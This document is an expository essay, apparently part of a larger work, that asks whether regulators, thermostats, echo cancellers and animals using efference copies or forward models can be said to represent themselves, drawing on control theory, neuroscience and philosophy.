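In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider an outcome that depends on both a system and its regulator. They count regulation as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain.

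Suppose the weather is equally likely to be mild, cold or freezing, and the best heating settings for these are low, medium and high respectively. If a regulator chooses correctly on mild and freezing days but picks medium or high with equal probability on cold days, the room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and hot with probability 1/6. The entropy of this outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose medium on cold days, the room would always be comfortable and the entropy would be zero.

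The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same condition in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more probable outcome. If its different responses all lead to the same outcome, varying them does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each condition of the system, which they write as a mapping h from the system's states S to the regulator's states R.

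Conant and Ashby call a good regulator a model of its system because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". But a mapping can give the same response to every condition, so even a heater jammed at medium is related to the weather by a mapping. The theorem does not require the regulator to store information about the system, predict it or share its structure. John Wentworth, a researcher who later strengthened the theorem, thought it might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen.

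The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it counts low entropy as success even when the outcome is bad. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, a low-entropy outcome that would kill anybody inside. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets fill with garbage unless somebody intervenes, and where intervention only sometimes works. A regulator that did nothing would count as good because it would make the outcome certain. Wentworth replies that one can choose the outcome variable so that minimising its entropy amounts to getting what one wants. This answers the objection about success, but the meaning of "model" is as weak as before.

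Conant and Ashby list many definitions of a model, find no natural boundary between models and other things, and admit that an author could make almost any claim and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still conclude that the brain must model its environment, but even if that is true, their theorem gives no reason to think that the brain must also model itself.

Wentworth's version also requires a system to store information from one set of data and use it later, when a further input determines which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the system can do well at all of them only if it has stored everything the data could reveal about the world that bears on the best choice. It is then much more reasonable to call the stored information a model, because the system has kept it for tasks it has not yet faced.

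The integral controller does badly by this standard. Suppose someone raises the set point from 20 to 22 while the window is open. The room now needs 27 units of heat, but the integrator is still at 25 and can rise only after the controller detects an error. A controller that stored the disturbance separately, as −5, could subtract it from the new set point and supply the right amount at once.

### A copy of whatever causes the disturbance

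In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result, the internal model principle. A controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the plant changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

For the open window, the process is very simple. The disturbance stays at −5, so its rate of change is zero:

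d′ = 0

When the error is zero, the integrator's rule becomes z′ = 0.25 × 0 = 0, so z stays constant. A constant disturbance also has a rate of change of zero. In this sense, the integrator contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

This copy cannot fully cancel a disturbance that varies. Suppose d rises and falls by 5 units every 24 hours as the sun warms the walls and they cool again. With the same integral controller, the room's temperature will swing by about 4 degrees either way. To cancel the disturbance exactly, the controller needs a component that keeps rising and falling every 24 hours even when the error is zero. Feedback adjusts the size and timing of the component's swing until it cancels the sun's effect.

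In Wonham's more abstract version, the proof depends on four conditions:

- The whole system eventually settles into a stable pattern, whatever its starting state.
- In that pattern, regulation is perfect.
- While regulation is perfect, nothing outside the controller affects how its state changes.
- Differences in the environment show up, sooner or later, as differences in the controller's state.

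If all four hold, each state of the environment corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the two change in step. Letting the environment change for an hour and then finding the corresponding controller state gives the same result as finding the corresponding state first and then letting the controller run for an hour.

The requirement that nothing outside affects the controller looks like the opposite of feedback, as *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, acknowledges. The justification is that the controller receives only the error signal, so it has nothing to respond to when that signal is zero. Wonham compares this to Mark Twain learning, as an apprentice river pilot, to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

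This is a better notion of a model than a mapping, because the controller must reproduce how something changes and can get it wrong. If a neighbouring factory heats the walls on a 20-hour cycle, a controller built for a 24-hour cycle has the wrong period and the error returns. The integrator is a weaker example because it reproduces only constancy, which any unchanging object also has. But even the 24-hour component models what disturbs the room and contains nothing about the controller.

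### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved a version of Conant and Ashby's claim for every successful regulator. Their paper, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, replaces the mapping with beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator.

An on/off thermostat shows how the theorem works. Suppose the room warms by one degree in each time step if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. After each step, the sensor gives a reading of "low" at 19 or below, "high" at 21 or above, and "middle" at 20. A low reading switches the heater on, a high reading switches it off, and a middle reading leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it goes through this cycle:

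| Heater | Temperature at start | Temperature after one step | Sensor reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Middle | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | High | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Middle | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Low | On |

An observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of thermostat state and room state that count as success. Here the good set might be every combination in which the room temperature is between 19 and 21. The observer then looks for a regulating set R inside the good set. R must contain at least one combination, and a system that starts in R must never leave it. The four combinations of heater and starting temperature in the table form such a set.

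The beliefs come directly from R. If the thermostat is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when the heater is off.

These beliefs also change as a reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next, and would conclude from a high reading that it was 21. The same reading switches the heater off, and the belief that goes with "off" is that the room is at 20 or 21. This is less precise than the reasoner's conclusion, but the theorem allows the thermostat to lose information as long as its new belief includes every temperature the reasoner would still consider possible.

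Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent keeps the whole system inside the regulating set R, and so inside the good set, exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistently updating beliefs and a goal that it "believes" is satisfied in every state. The proof is short because the beliefs are R written in another form.

The beliefs attributed to a thermostat depend partly on the observer. Someone who asked only that the room stay between 15 and 25 could choose a larger regulating set and attribute much vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, such as that the room is somewhere from 15 to 24 when the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. But the interpretation must also fit how the thermostat and the room behave. If the heater is on and the supposed belief is that the room is at exactly 19, the next middle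 reading leaves the heater on with the room at 20, so the belief fails to update correctly.

The theorem covers every successful regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer who credits it with a belief about the door must always credit it with the same belief. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's model of a case, which changes with each clue. They think most interesting systems fall between the two, and they leave for later work the question of how much a model must change with its owner's state before we should take it seriously.

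The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that controls its own temperature, but it does not show that the animal has a model of itself. ψ always pairs a state of the agent with states of the environment, so the resulting beliefs are about the environment even when the regulated variable is inside the agent. An observer could obtain beliefs about part of the agent only by drawing the boundary differently, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the new boundary. In the thermostat that monitors its own switch, for example, someone could count the timer as the agent and the relay as its environment, and then attribute beliefs about the relay to the timer.

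### A model that includes the controller

A related paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), does produce a model that covers the controller. It restates the principle for a system made of an environment, a plant and a controller. Under its definition, one system is a model of another if its states and changes are a simplified version of the other's. Several states of the larger system may correspond to one state of the model, but the two must change in step.

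Baltieri and colleagues argue that the conditions for the internal model principle first imply that, once regulation is perfect, the controller is a model of the full system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The usual, narrower conclusion that the controller models the environment also requires assuming that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the full system. They consider this assumption strong and difficult to motivate.

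In the integral controller's room, the full system has a disturbance, a temperature and a stored value. With the set point at 20, some of its settled states are (0, 20, 20), (−3, 20, 23) and (−5, 20, 25). Deleting the first two numbers gives the model. Someone who understood the set-up and saw only the stored 25 could work out the other two numbers.

The controller's apparent model of itself is trivial. The third number in the full state is the controller's stored value, and the model represents it by that same stored value, so this part of the model could never be wrong. Only the model's correspondence with the room and the window is informative.

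Baltieri and colleagues also connect this kind of model with Bayesian reasoning, in which a reasoner revises beliefs as evidence arrives. Their version covers only what is possible, without probabilities. If an observer treats each controller state as a belief that the full system is in one of the states compatible with it, these beliefs change consistently. They change without using evidence, however, because the theorem applies only once regulation is perfect and the error signal no longer affects the controller. The beliefs also never overlap, whereas the on/off thermostat's two beliefs are both compatible with the room being at 20. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorist's notion of a model is a rather restricted case of the Bayesian one.

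They treat such a model as a relation between descriptions of systems, which a designer or theorist can state from outside, and contrast it with an internal model in the sense of an actual mechanism. They also point out that many controllers don't meet the condition that nothing outside affects the controller during successful regulation. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy temperature within a margin must keep responding to the noise.

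### Models as shared information

Ruffini's account dispenses with perfect regulation. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures the complexity K of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A regulator R contains a model of a world W if describing the two together takes less than describing them separately:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0

M is the information that they share. Ruffini then compares a record of the world's output with the regulator switched on and the same record with it switched off. If the record is simpler with the regulator on, the difference in complexity, Δ, is positive and the regulator is good. The main theorem limits how probable any particular pair of world and regulator can be, given the observed output and the complexity of the output with the regulator off:

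probability of (W, R) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

C is a constant. This limit halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. Assuming that shorter programs are more probable to begin with, a large improvement in simplicity is therefore strong evidence that the regulator and the world share information.

Ruffini applies this to a home thermostat. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, so it lacks the internal model needed to hold a room at exactly one temperature. The temperature keeps rising and falling between two limits, but this regular pattern is usually easier to describe than the temperature of an unregulated room. On Ruffini's account, the thermostat contains a very compressed model in which heating warms the room, the room changes slowly and the set point stays much the same.

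The example depends on the weather. On a calm winter day, an unheated room may settle at a constant temperature, which is even simpler to describe than the thermostat's cycle. The thermostat would then make the temperature record more complex, so it would not count as a good regulator. Ruffini advises choosing a measurement that isn't already simple with the regulator off. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that failing the test shows little about what a device contains.

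A more serious problem is that shared information is symmetrical. If the thermostat contains a model of the room because the two share information, then the room contains a model of the thermostat. Everything also shares as much information as possible with itself, because anyone who already has a description of a thing needs almost nothing more to describe it. So if we replace W with R in the definition, every device, even a doorstop, contains a perfect model of itself. Ruffini doesn't propose the definition as a test for self-models, and it is a sensible measure of dependence between two different things, but it can't explain what it takes to contain a model of oneself.

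The criterion therefore excludes very little if "contains a model" means only that one of these relations holds. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, every successful regulator has a model, but it is a model of the regulator's environment. Under the other two accounts, the controller can be one of the things modelled, but only because everything corresponds to itself. Anyone who infers from Conant and Ashby's theorem that a well-regulated machine must have a self-model still has to show that the machine has a model in a substantial sense and that the model is about the machine.

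### Whether an engineer can check

Many engineers would say that an ordinary thermostat contains no model. Richard Kennaway defends this view in comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post uses the example of a thermostat that measures outside conditions and sets the heating to suit them. Kennaway objects that a real room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which its own actions affect. This creates a causal loop, which the theorem's diagram does not include.

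Other commenters reply that if time is divided into short steps, the temperature at one step affects the heater, which affects the temperature at the next. Kennaway answers that this only hides the circularity, and that a mechanical thermostat has no time steps. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem covered controllers that respond to errors, although they called that method "primitive" because the controller can't respond until an error has occurred.

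The disagreement about the diagram matters little, because even if the theorem applies, it shows only that the best simple regulator has a fixed response to each condition. The on/off thermostat lacks even this if the condition is just the present temperature, because its heater may be on or off at 20 degrees.

Kennaway's stronger argument is about what is inside the device. If somebody replaced the heater with one twice as powerful, the thermostat would work just as well, because nothing in it corresponds to the heater's power. The designer has to know about the room and the heater to choose a suitable heater and place the sensor well, but none of this knowledge has to be built into the thermostat. Kennaway adds that even a commercial device for precise temperature control senses only the temperature it controls, and there is no sign of a model in its manual. Some other controllers contain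 a part that calculates how the plant will respond to a command, and an engineer can find that part in the circuit diagram or the code.

One advantage of this view is that people can settle disputes by looking. It also separates the designer's knowledge from the controller's, which Ruffini's account of the thermostat does not do. The thermostat works because heating warms a room, but a fireplace depends on the same fact, so this dependence doesn't show that the thermostat represents it.

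Inspecting a controller's parts doesn't always settle whether it contains a model, however. Kennaway finds no model in a PID controller, while Wonham counts its integrator as an internal model. They could agree on exactly how the integrator works and still disagree about this, because Kennaway requires a part that behaves like the plant and Wonham requires one that behaves like the source of the disturbance. Kennaway's verdict on the integrator seems better, because keeping a number constant is too little to count as modelling a window. The component with a 24-hour rhythm is harder to dismiss. An engineer who found it in the code would probably say that the controller contained a model of the daily cycle, though not of the room.

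The engineers and the observers can both be right because they answer different questions. Virgo and colleagues show when it is consistent to describe a regulator as having beliefs, whereas Kennaway asks whether some part of the regulator functions as a model. A criterion for self-representation needs the engineers' sense of "model", because an observer can attribute a model to any regulator that succeeds, and so attribution can't separate systems that represent themselves from systems that don't. The Digital Consciousness Model's self-representation indicator is already closer to the engineers' sense, since it is based on distinctive structures or functions inside the system.

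This interpretation would exclude the on/off thermostat and the integral controller, but it would still admit some very simple machines. Suppose a thermostat's sensor lags the air temperature by six minutes. An engineer could store that figure in the controller, along with a rule for correcting the reading. If the reading is rising by 2 degrees an hour, the rule adds 0.2 degrees. The controller now contains a small model of how its own sensor behaves, and it uses the model every time it reads the temperature. If someone fits a faster sensor without updating the figure, the model will no longer describe the thermostat correctly.

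## Efference copies

A thermostat that corrects for its slow sensor uses one fact about itself, and that fact stays the same until somebody changes the sensor. A moving animal has to correct for its own movement, which changes all the time. When a fly turns right, everything it sees slides left across its eyes. The same thing would happen if the fly kept still and its surroundings turned left, and nothing in the eye distinguishes the two cases.

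An efference copy is a copy of a command to the muscles that goes to the parts of the nervous system that process the senses. It can distinguish sensory input that an animal causes by its own actions from input with an outside cause, which is called exafference. The German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the idea in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950) and named the self-caused input reafference. Physiologists had mostly studied reflexes, asking what movement a stimulus produces. In a passage that Hoffmann (2018) quotes, von Holst and Mittelstaedt start from the movement instead and ask what happens in the nervous system to the sensory signals it causes.

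Suppose an animal turns 30 degrees to the right, and count shifts to the right as positive. If nothing else moves, the image should shift by −30 degrees. The eyes register a shift of −25. Subtracting the expected shift from the observed one gives

−25 − (−30) = 5

The animal's own turn accounts for −30 degrees, so the other 5 must come from the world turning slightly to the right. This remainder is an error signal, measured against a prediction instead of a set point.

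Flies need some such correction because they have a reflex that turns them along with their surroundings. If an experimenter rotates a striped drum around a fly, the fly turns with it. A fly that chose to turn right would see the stripes move left, and the reflex should turn it back. Yet flies in a stationary drum turn without difficulty. If the reflex responds only to the motion left after the correction, a voluntary turn among stationary stripes would not trigger it.

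### A fly with its head upside down

To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that it saw left and right reversed. According to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021), they held the head in place with wax, and the fly circled in either direction, apparently at random, but moved almost normally in the dark.

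The subtraction explains the circling. When this fly turns 30 degrees to the right, the image shifts by +30 degrees, but the expected shift is still −30:

30 − (−30) = 60

The two numbers now add together instead of cancelling. The reflex responds as if the world had turned 60 degrees to the right, so it turns the fly further right, which shifts the image again.

The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry found much the same in fish, also in 1950. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other, which made the fish circle. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the brain that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed the balance organs or other brain regions. Sperry proposed that the motor system sends a "corollary discharge" to the visual system.

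Neither experiment proves that an efference copy exists. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, point out that any feedback loop would produce circling if somebody reversed its sign. Mittelstaedt himself recognised in 1951 that the fly could manage without a copy, simply by adding a turning command to the reflex. Suppose the reflex turns the fly by 2 degrees for every degree that the image shifts, and the fly issues a command that would turn it 90 degrees without the reflex. With the head the right way up, the reflex opposes the turn T:

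T = 90 − 2T, so T = 30

When the fly's head is upside down, the reflex adds to the turn, and T = 90 + 2T has no positive solution. The turn keeps growing until the fly can turn no faster. A plain feedback controller, with no information about its own commands, would therefore circle too. William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour based on feedback control, similarly argued that small changes make von Holst's model an ordinary negative feedback controller.

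The upside-down fly shows that the brain doesn't just ignore vision during a turn, because if it did, the fly would not circle. Sperry's surgery is harder to interpret, since removing the visual part of any feedback loop would stop the loop from running away.

Heisenberg and Wolf got better evidence by gluing fruit flies to an instrument that measured how hard they tried to turn, and surrounding them with a panorama that a motor could rotate. The flies still made attempts to turn, each lasting about half a second. They did not respond if the panorama moved during an attempt as it would have in a real turn, but if it moved the opposite way, they responded with a fast, vigorous attempt to turn. A plain feedback loop should respond to both movements, and a fly that ignored vision should respond to neither. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze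 stabilization system*, report that motor-related signals silence an identified visual neuron associated with the reflex during rapid turns. Fruit flies, at least, seem to use something like an efference copy.

### How a cricket silences its own song

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and the song exceeds 100 decibels at the source. Its ears are on its front legs, so the song could leave them too insensitive to hear anything else. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a single neuron that prevents this loss of sensitivity.

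Poulet and Hedwig made crickets sing by injecting a drug into the brain, and recorded from inside neurons of the auditory pathway. These neurons responded less to the cricket's own song than to equally loud sounds heard while the cricket was at rest. To find out why, they removed one forewing, so that the cricket moved the other but made no sound. The auditory neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing. This inhibition could have come from the motor system or from sensors that detected the wing's movement, so they cut the motor and sensory nerves, except those from the ears. The cricket could no longer sing, but its nervous system kept producing the rhythm of the song. The inhibition continued in time with that rhythm, so the inhibition must have come from the motor system.

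In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), Poulet and Hedwig identified the neuron that inhibits a cricket's auditory neurons while it sings. This neuron doesn't help generate the song or move the wings. When they activated it, the auditory neurons responded less to sound, and when they inactivated it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014) found similar inhibition in neurons that respond to wind, which may explain why a singing cricket doesn't run away from the draught its own wings make.

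The cricket's neuron turns hearing down whenever the wings should be making a noise, rather than subtracting an expected sound, so it would also muffle another cricket's chirp at the same moment. Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for signals that subtract, and use "corollary discharge" for any signal from the motor system that affects the senses. Poulet told Live Science that it was difficult to say whether crickets can distinguish their own sounds from those of others.

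The neuron is still a better candidate for self-representation than the lamp in the thermostat that monitors its own switch. Its activity follows the song rhythm that causes it, and its function comes from evolution rather than an engineer. It can also be wrong, as when it signalled a song in crickets that could not sing. But it only reduces the cricket's hearing, so one could describe it as a command to the auditory system without supposing that it represents the song.

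That description works less well for the African electric fish that Fukutomi and Carlson study. These fish emit electric pulses both to communicate and to sense nearby objects. A signal from the motor system blocks the response to the fish's own pulse in communication, where the pulse is noise, but strengthens the response in object sensing, where the pulse carries the information the fish needs. The signals for both effects pass through the same relay in the brain. The motor signal can't be described as a single command to a sense organ, but both effects make sense if it indicates that the fish is emitting a pulse. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (2021) also objects to treating self-caused input merely as a disturbance, because animals often have to act to perceive.

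An efference copy can be wrong. Michael Bennett and A. B. Steinbach paralysed fish so that the brain issued commands but no pulses followed. When the experimenters supplied a pulse shortly after a command, the communication pathway did not respond, because the brain had processed their pulse as the fish's own.

### The echo canceller in a telephone

Engineers use the same kind of subtraction in speakerphones. Suppose Ann calls Ben, who is using a speakerphone. Ann's voice comes out of Ben's loudspeaker, bounces off the walls and enters his microphone. Without an echo canceller to subtract this echo, Ann would hear herself a moment later.

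As Aalto University's *Echo cancellation* explains, the phone already has the signal that it sends to its loudspeaker. It also stores an estimate of how the room delays, weakens and repeats a sound on its way to the microphone. From these it calculates the echo it should receive, and subtracts it:

signal sent to Ann = microphone signal − estimated echo

If the estimated echo at one instant is −30 units and the microphone picks up −25, the phone subtracts the estimate and sends the remainder, 5, which is Ben's voice. The phone also uses the remainder to improve its estimate of the room, which changes when someone opens a door or moves a chair.

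Seidel, Enzner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Kalman Filters for Acoustic Echo Cancellation* that a large remainder may mean the room has changed, in which case the estimate should change quickly, or that Ben is talking, in which case it should change slowly. In a simulation from Aalto University, the canceller cut the power of the echo by a factor of about 740 when only the distant voice was present. When a second person began to speak near the microphone, a canceller that kept adjusting its estimate cut the echo's power by a factor of only 13, while one that stopped adjusting at that moment cut it by a factor of about 1,800. If the estimate is badly wrong, subtracting it can increase the echo and set off runaway feedback, much like the feedback that makes the upside-down fly circle.

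The echo canceller in a speakerphone separates sound that the phone caused from sound that it did not. On the function account, the phone represents itself in a weak sense, though few people would say so, because the estimated echo is there to indicate the effect of the phone's own loudspeaker, just as the lamp was there to indicate the thermostat's own relay. But the phone does not represent the loudspeaker as its own, just as the heated house did not represent its temperature as its own. The microphone and loudspeaker can even belong to different devices.

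### Does the comparison produce a sense of agency?

Some psychologists and philosophers have used this kind of comparison to explain the sense of agency, the feeling of performing an action oneself. The psychologist Chris Frith and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the comparator account. *Prosthetic embodiment*, a review of research on artificial limbs, describes its steps. The brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the feedback from the movement. If the actual feedback matches the prediction, the person feels that they made the movement. Frith suggested that a fault in this process might explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that somebody else is controlling their limbs.

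However, a match between predicted and observed change isn't enough to make someone feel they are performing an action. Someone sitting still in a quiet room issues no command, expects no change and observes none. The prediction is perfect, but there is no action for them to feel they are performing. A mismatch doesn't always remove the feeling either. A person who turns their head by 30 degrees and sees the scene shift by 25 still feels that they turned their head.

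Frith could reply that the comparison matters only when there is a command, and that the brain tolerates small discrepancies. But then the command may account for most of the sense of agency. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) argue in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that a model based on the motor signal alone is simpler and explains the sense of agency for one's own movements equally well. They add that standard experiments instead study the feeling of having caused an event in the surroundings.

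Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, doubts that the comparison produces any distinctive feeling. It might control movement unconsciously, and Grünbaum argues that the experiments do not make this less probable than the comparator account. Glenn Carruthers, who had defended a version of the account, acknowledges growing unease about it. A rival view is that the comparison is only one of many cues the brain weighs.

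Shevlin's objection from simple machines applies here too, because the echo canceller compares a prediction with feedback and presumably has no sense of agency.

In *Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience*, Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues (2011) borrow William James's distinction between the "Me", the self as an object one can describe or recognise, and the "I", the self as the one who perceives and acts. Brain-imaging studies that ask people to judge their own personalities or recognise their own faces are about the "Me". Christoff and colleagues think the "I" depends on processes that relate outgoing commands to their sensory effects, and so separate what the organism did from what happened to it. When someone bites a lemon, the relation between the bite and the sour taste helps make the experience one of their own tasting. Their other main example is the regulation of the body's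 internal state.

They call such processes "self-specifying" but concede that the basic ones "do not involve any representation of the self per se", so they are not proposing a criterion for self-representation. They do hold that self-experience is present wherever there is a perspective of this kind, and that relating commands to their effects produces that perspective. Taken literally, this would mean that a speakerphone has self-experience, unless they can say what being alive adds. *Self and brain*, a reply to their paper, suggests that a more basic subjectivity may come before any sensorimotor or bodily regulation. In that case, separating one's own effects from other events would not be what makes something a subject.

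### Information about oneself without a representation of oneself

Christoff and colleagues' concession depends on the difference between using information that happens to be about oneself and representing oneself as the one it is about. The philosopher John Perry noticed something similar in talk about the weather. Someone who says "It's raining" means that it is raining where they are, but none of their words refers to the place, which Perry called an "unarticulated constituent". As long as people discuss only the local weather, they don't need to mention the place.

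Kristina Musholt applies this idea to perception in a post on The Brains Blog, *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*. Seeing a cup within reach gives a person information about their own position and what they can do. But Musholt argues that the experience represents the cup and not the person. The cup always appears from that person's point of view, so the organism does not need to represent itself as well. She therefore distinguishes having a perspective from representing that one has it.

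Likewise, nothing has to indicate whose commands the fly's efference copy carries, because only that fly's commands reach its visual system. The copy may represent a turn, and since the turn is the fly's own, this would be self-representation in the weak sense that applied to the phone. But the copy doesn't represent the fly as the one turning, and Kriegel's essential self-representation requires something closer to that.

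Musholt's other argument starts from judgements that philosophers call immune to error through misidentification. Someone who feels that their legs are crossed may be wrong about the position of their legs, but it would be odd for them to wonder whether the crossed legs they feel are somebody else's. Musholt explains this by saying that the experience doesn't represent the self at all, so it cannot misrepresent it.

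José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, arguing that perception represents the self, though without concepts. A commenter on Musholt's post, who also thinks vision explicitly represents the perceiver's position, asked whether such a view could explain the immunity too. Musholt admitted she wasn't certain she had a convincing argument that it couldn't. The word "I" suggests that it could, because it represents the speaker even though a speaker who uses it can't accidentally refer to somebody else. Musholt's argument from unnecessary work is stronger, at least for flies, since their turning reflex gives no reason to think anything in them represents the fly.

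### How a system could come to represent itself explicitly

Musholt (2013) argues in *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content* that anyone who explains self-conscious thought must explain how creatures get from implicit information about themselves to explicit self-representation. Her book *Thinking about Oneself* describes a gradual transition that depends partly on becoming aware of others. The weather example suggests why others matter, since people have to mention places once they compare the weather here with the weather elsewhere. Similarly, a system has a use for representing itself when it keeps track of the same sort of fact about itself and others and must distinguish the two.

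In another of Perry's examples, he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he represented that person as himself.

An engineer could build something similar from three speakerphones in one meeting room. Each phone receives a copy of all three loudspeaker signals and subtracts all three echoes, so it needs no record of which loudspeaker is its own. But suppose the engineer adds a rule that any phone whose loudspeaker is too loud must turn itself down. When a central device announces that phone 2 is too loud, each phone has to compare that number with its own stored number. If an installer has given phone 3 the number 2 by mistake, phone 3 also turns itself down, applying correct information about phone 2's volume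 to the wrong phone.

An ordinary echo canceller can't make this kind of mistake. The paralysed electric fish made a different one when its brain processed an outside pulse as its own. That mistake requires only a signal that wrongly indicates that a pulse has gone out, not anything that could have indicated a different fish.

Two kinds of evidence would therefore suggest that a system represents itself explicitly. The first is that information about the system from outside affects how it treats itself, as the central device's announcement does. The second is that the system can mistake another's state for its own because it has misidentified itself. Recognising oneself in a mirror is evidence of the first kind, and Christoff and colleagues note that only humans and a few other species seem able to do it.

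The three phones meet both conditions, although a programmer could write the rule in a few lines. Someone who accepts that simple machines can represent themselves may be happy with this result. Musholt would probably say that the phones lack concepts, which she associates with thoughts that people can combine in many ways and use in many contexts. A phone can connect its number with being too loud, but it can't think that it is older than phone 3 or wonder whether it will be too loud tomorrow. A more elaborate phone could store many facts about itself and the others in the same form and use them for many purposes. On Musholt's gradual view, it would be hard to say how many facts and purposes would be enough.

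## Forward models and state estimators

The same muscle command moves an arm further if the arm is already swinging, and less if the hand is holding a kettle. To predict the movement, the nervous system therefore has to combine a copy of the command, called an efference copy, with the arm's current position and speed. A process that makes this prediction is called a forward model. An inverse model starts from a desired movement and computes the command that would produce it.

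Prediction is useful partly because feedback arrives late. According to Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, signals about the position of the arm take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect a movement, yet people who reach for something correct the path of the hand within the first 70. If the hand travels at one metre per second, information that is 200 milliseconds old puts it 20 centimetres behind its real position. A controller that relied on this information would keep pushing after the hand had arrived. A forward model can supply an estimate of the feedback before the feedback itself comes. (The figures don't prove that the brain predicts, because reflexes through the spinal cord respond to a stretched muscle in well under 70 milliseconds.)

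Feedback is also noisy. A sensor's readings vary a little even when the hand is still. Averaging many readings would remove most of the noise, but by the time the nervous system had collected them, a moving hand would be somewhere else. With a forward model, the nervous system can still use old readings by working out from them where the hand should be now.

### Predict, measure, correct

A state estimator combines a forward model's prediction with measurements. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, gives the example of a ship's navigators, who keep a model of the voyage on a map. At regular intervals they project the ship's position from its last estimated position, its speed and its rudder angle, then adjust the projection using bearings on landmarks or stars. They should rely mostly on the bearings when the currents are unpredictable and the bearings are good, and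 mostly on the projection when the sea is calm and the bearings are poor.

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, makes this adjustment exact. Take a hand that moves along a line, and let x be the estimate of its position in centimetres. The filter also stores a variance P, the average squared error it expects in x. A command should move the hand by u, but twitches and other disturbances add a variance of Q. The filter first predicts a position m with variance M:

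m = x + u, M = P + Q

A sensor then gives a reading z, whose noise has variance R. The filter calculates how much weight to give the reading, a number called the gain, and corrects its prediction:

K = M / (M + R)

new x = m + K(z − m), new P = (1 − K)M

Suppose the old estimate is 7 with a variance of 2, the command should move the hand 3 cm, and Q is 2. The prediction is then 10 with a variance of 4. The sensor reads 12, also with a variance of 4. The gain is 4/8, or 0.5, so the filter goes halfway from the prediction to the reading. The new estimate is 11 with a variance of 2, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading. With a poorer sensor that had a variance of 12, the gain would be 0.25 and the estimate 10.5.

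If the sensor fails completely, the gain is zero and the filter runs on predictions alone, so the variance of its estimate rises by 2 at every step. Unlike the integral controller's stored total, the filter's forward model behaves like the plant. It is therefore a model in the sense Kennaway wanted, and an engineer could find it in the code.

### Estimating the position of a hand in the dark

*Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1995) tested whether people estimate the positions of their hands in this way. Eight men made 300 movements each. On every trial, the participant placed his thumb on a target and saw his arm for two seconds. The light then went out, and he moved his hand slowly left or right until he heard a tone. A motor either helped the movement with a force of 3 newtons, resisted it with the same force, or did neither. He then used his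 other hand to move a cursor to where he thought his thumb was.

The participants thought their hands had moved further than they had. The overestimate reached 0.9 cm in one-second movements and gradually shrank in longer ones. The variance of their estimates also rose during the first second, then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. The helping force increased the overestimate and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

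If the brain relied on its motor commands alone, errors would accumulate, and both the overestimate and the variance would keep growing. If it relied on the senses alone, the model Wolpert and colleagues used predicts that people would underestimate the distance. A Kalman filter that uses both reproduces the pattern. The participant has just seen his arm, so the estimate is accurate at first and the filter relies mainly on its forward model. As the prediction becomes less certain, the filter gives more weight to the senses.

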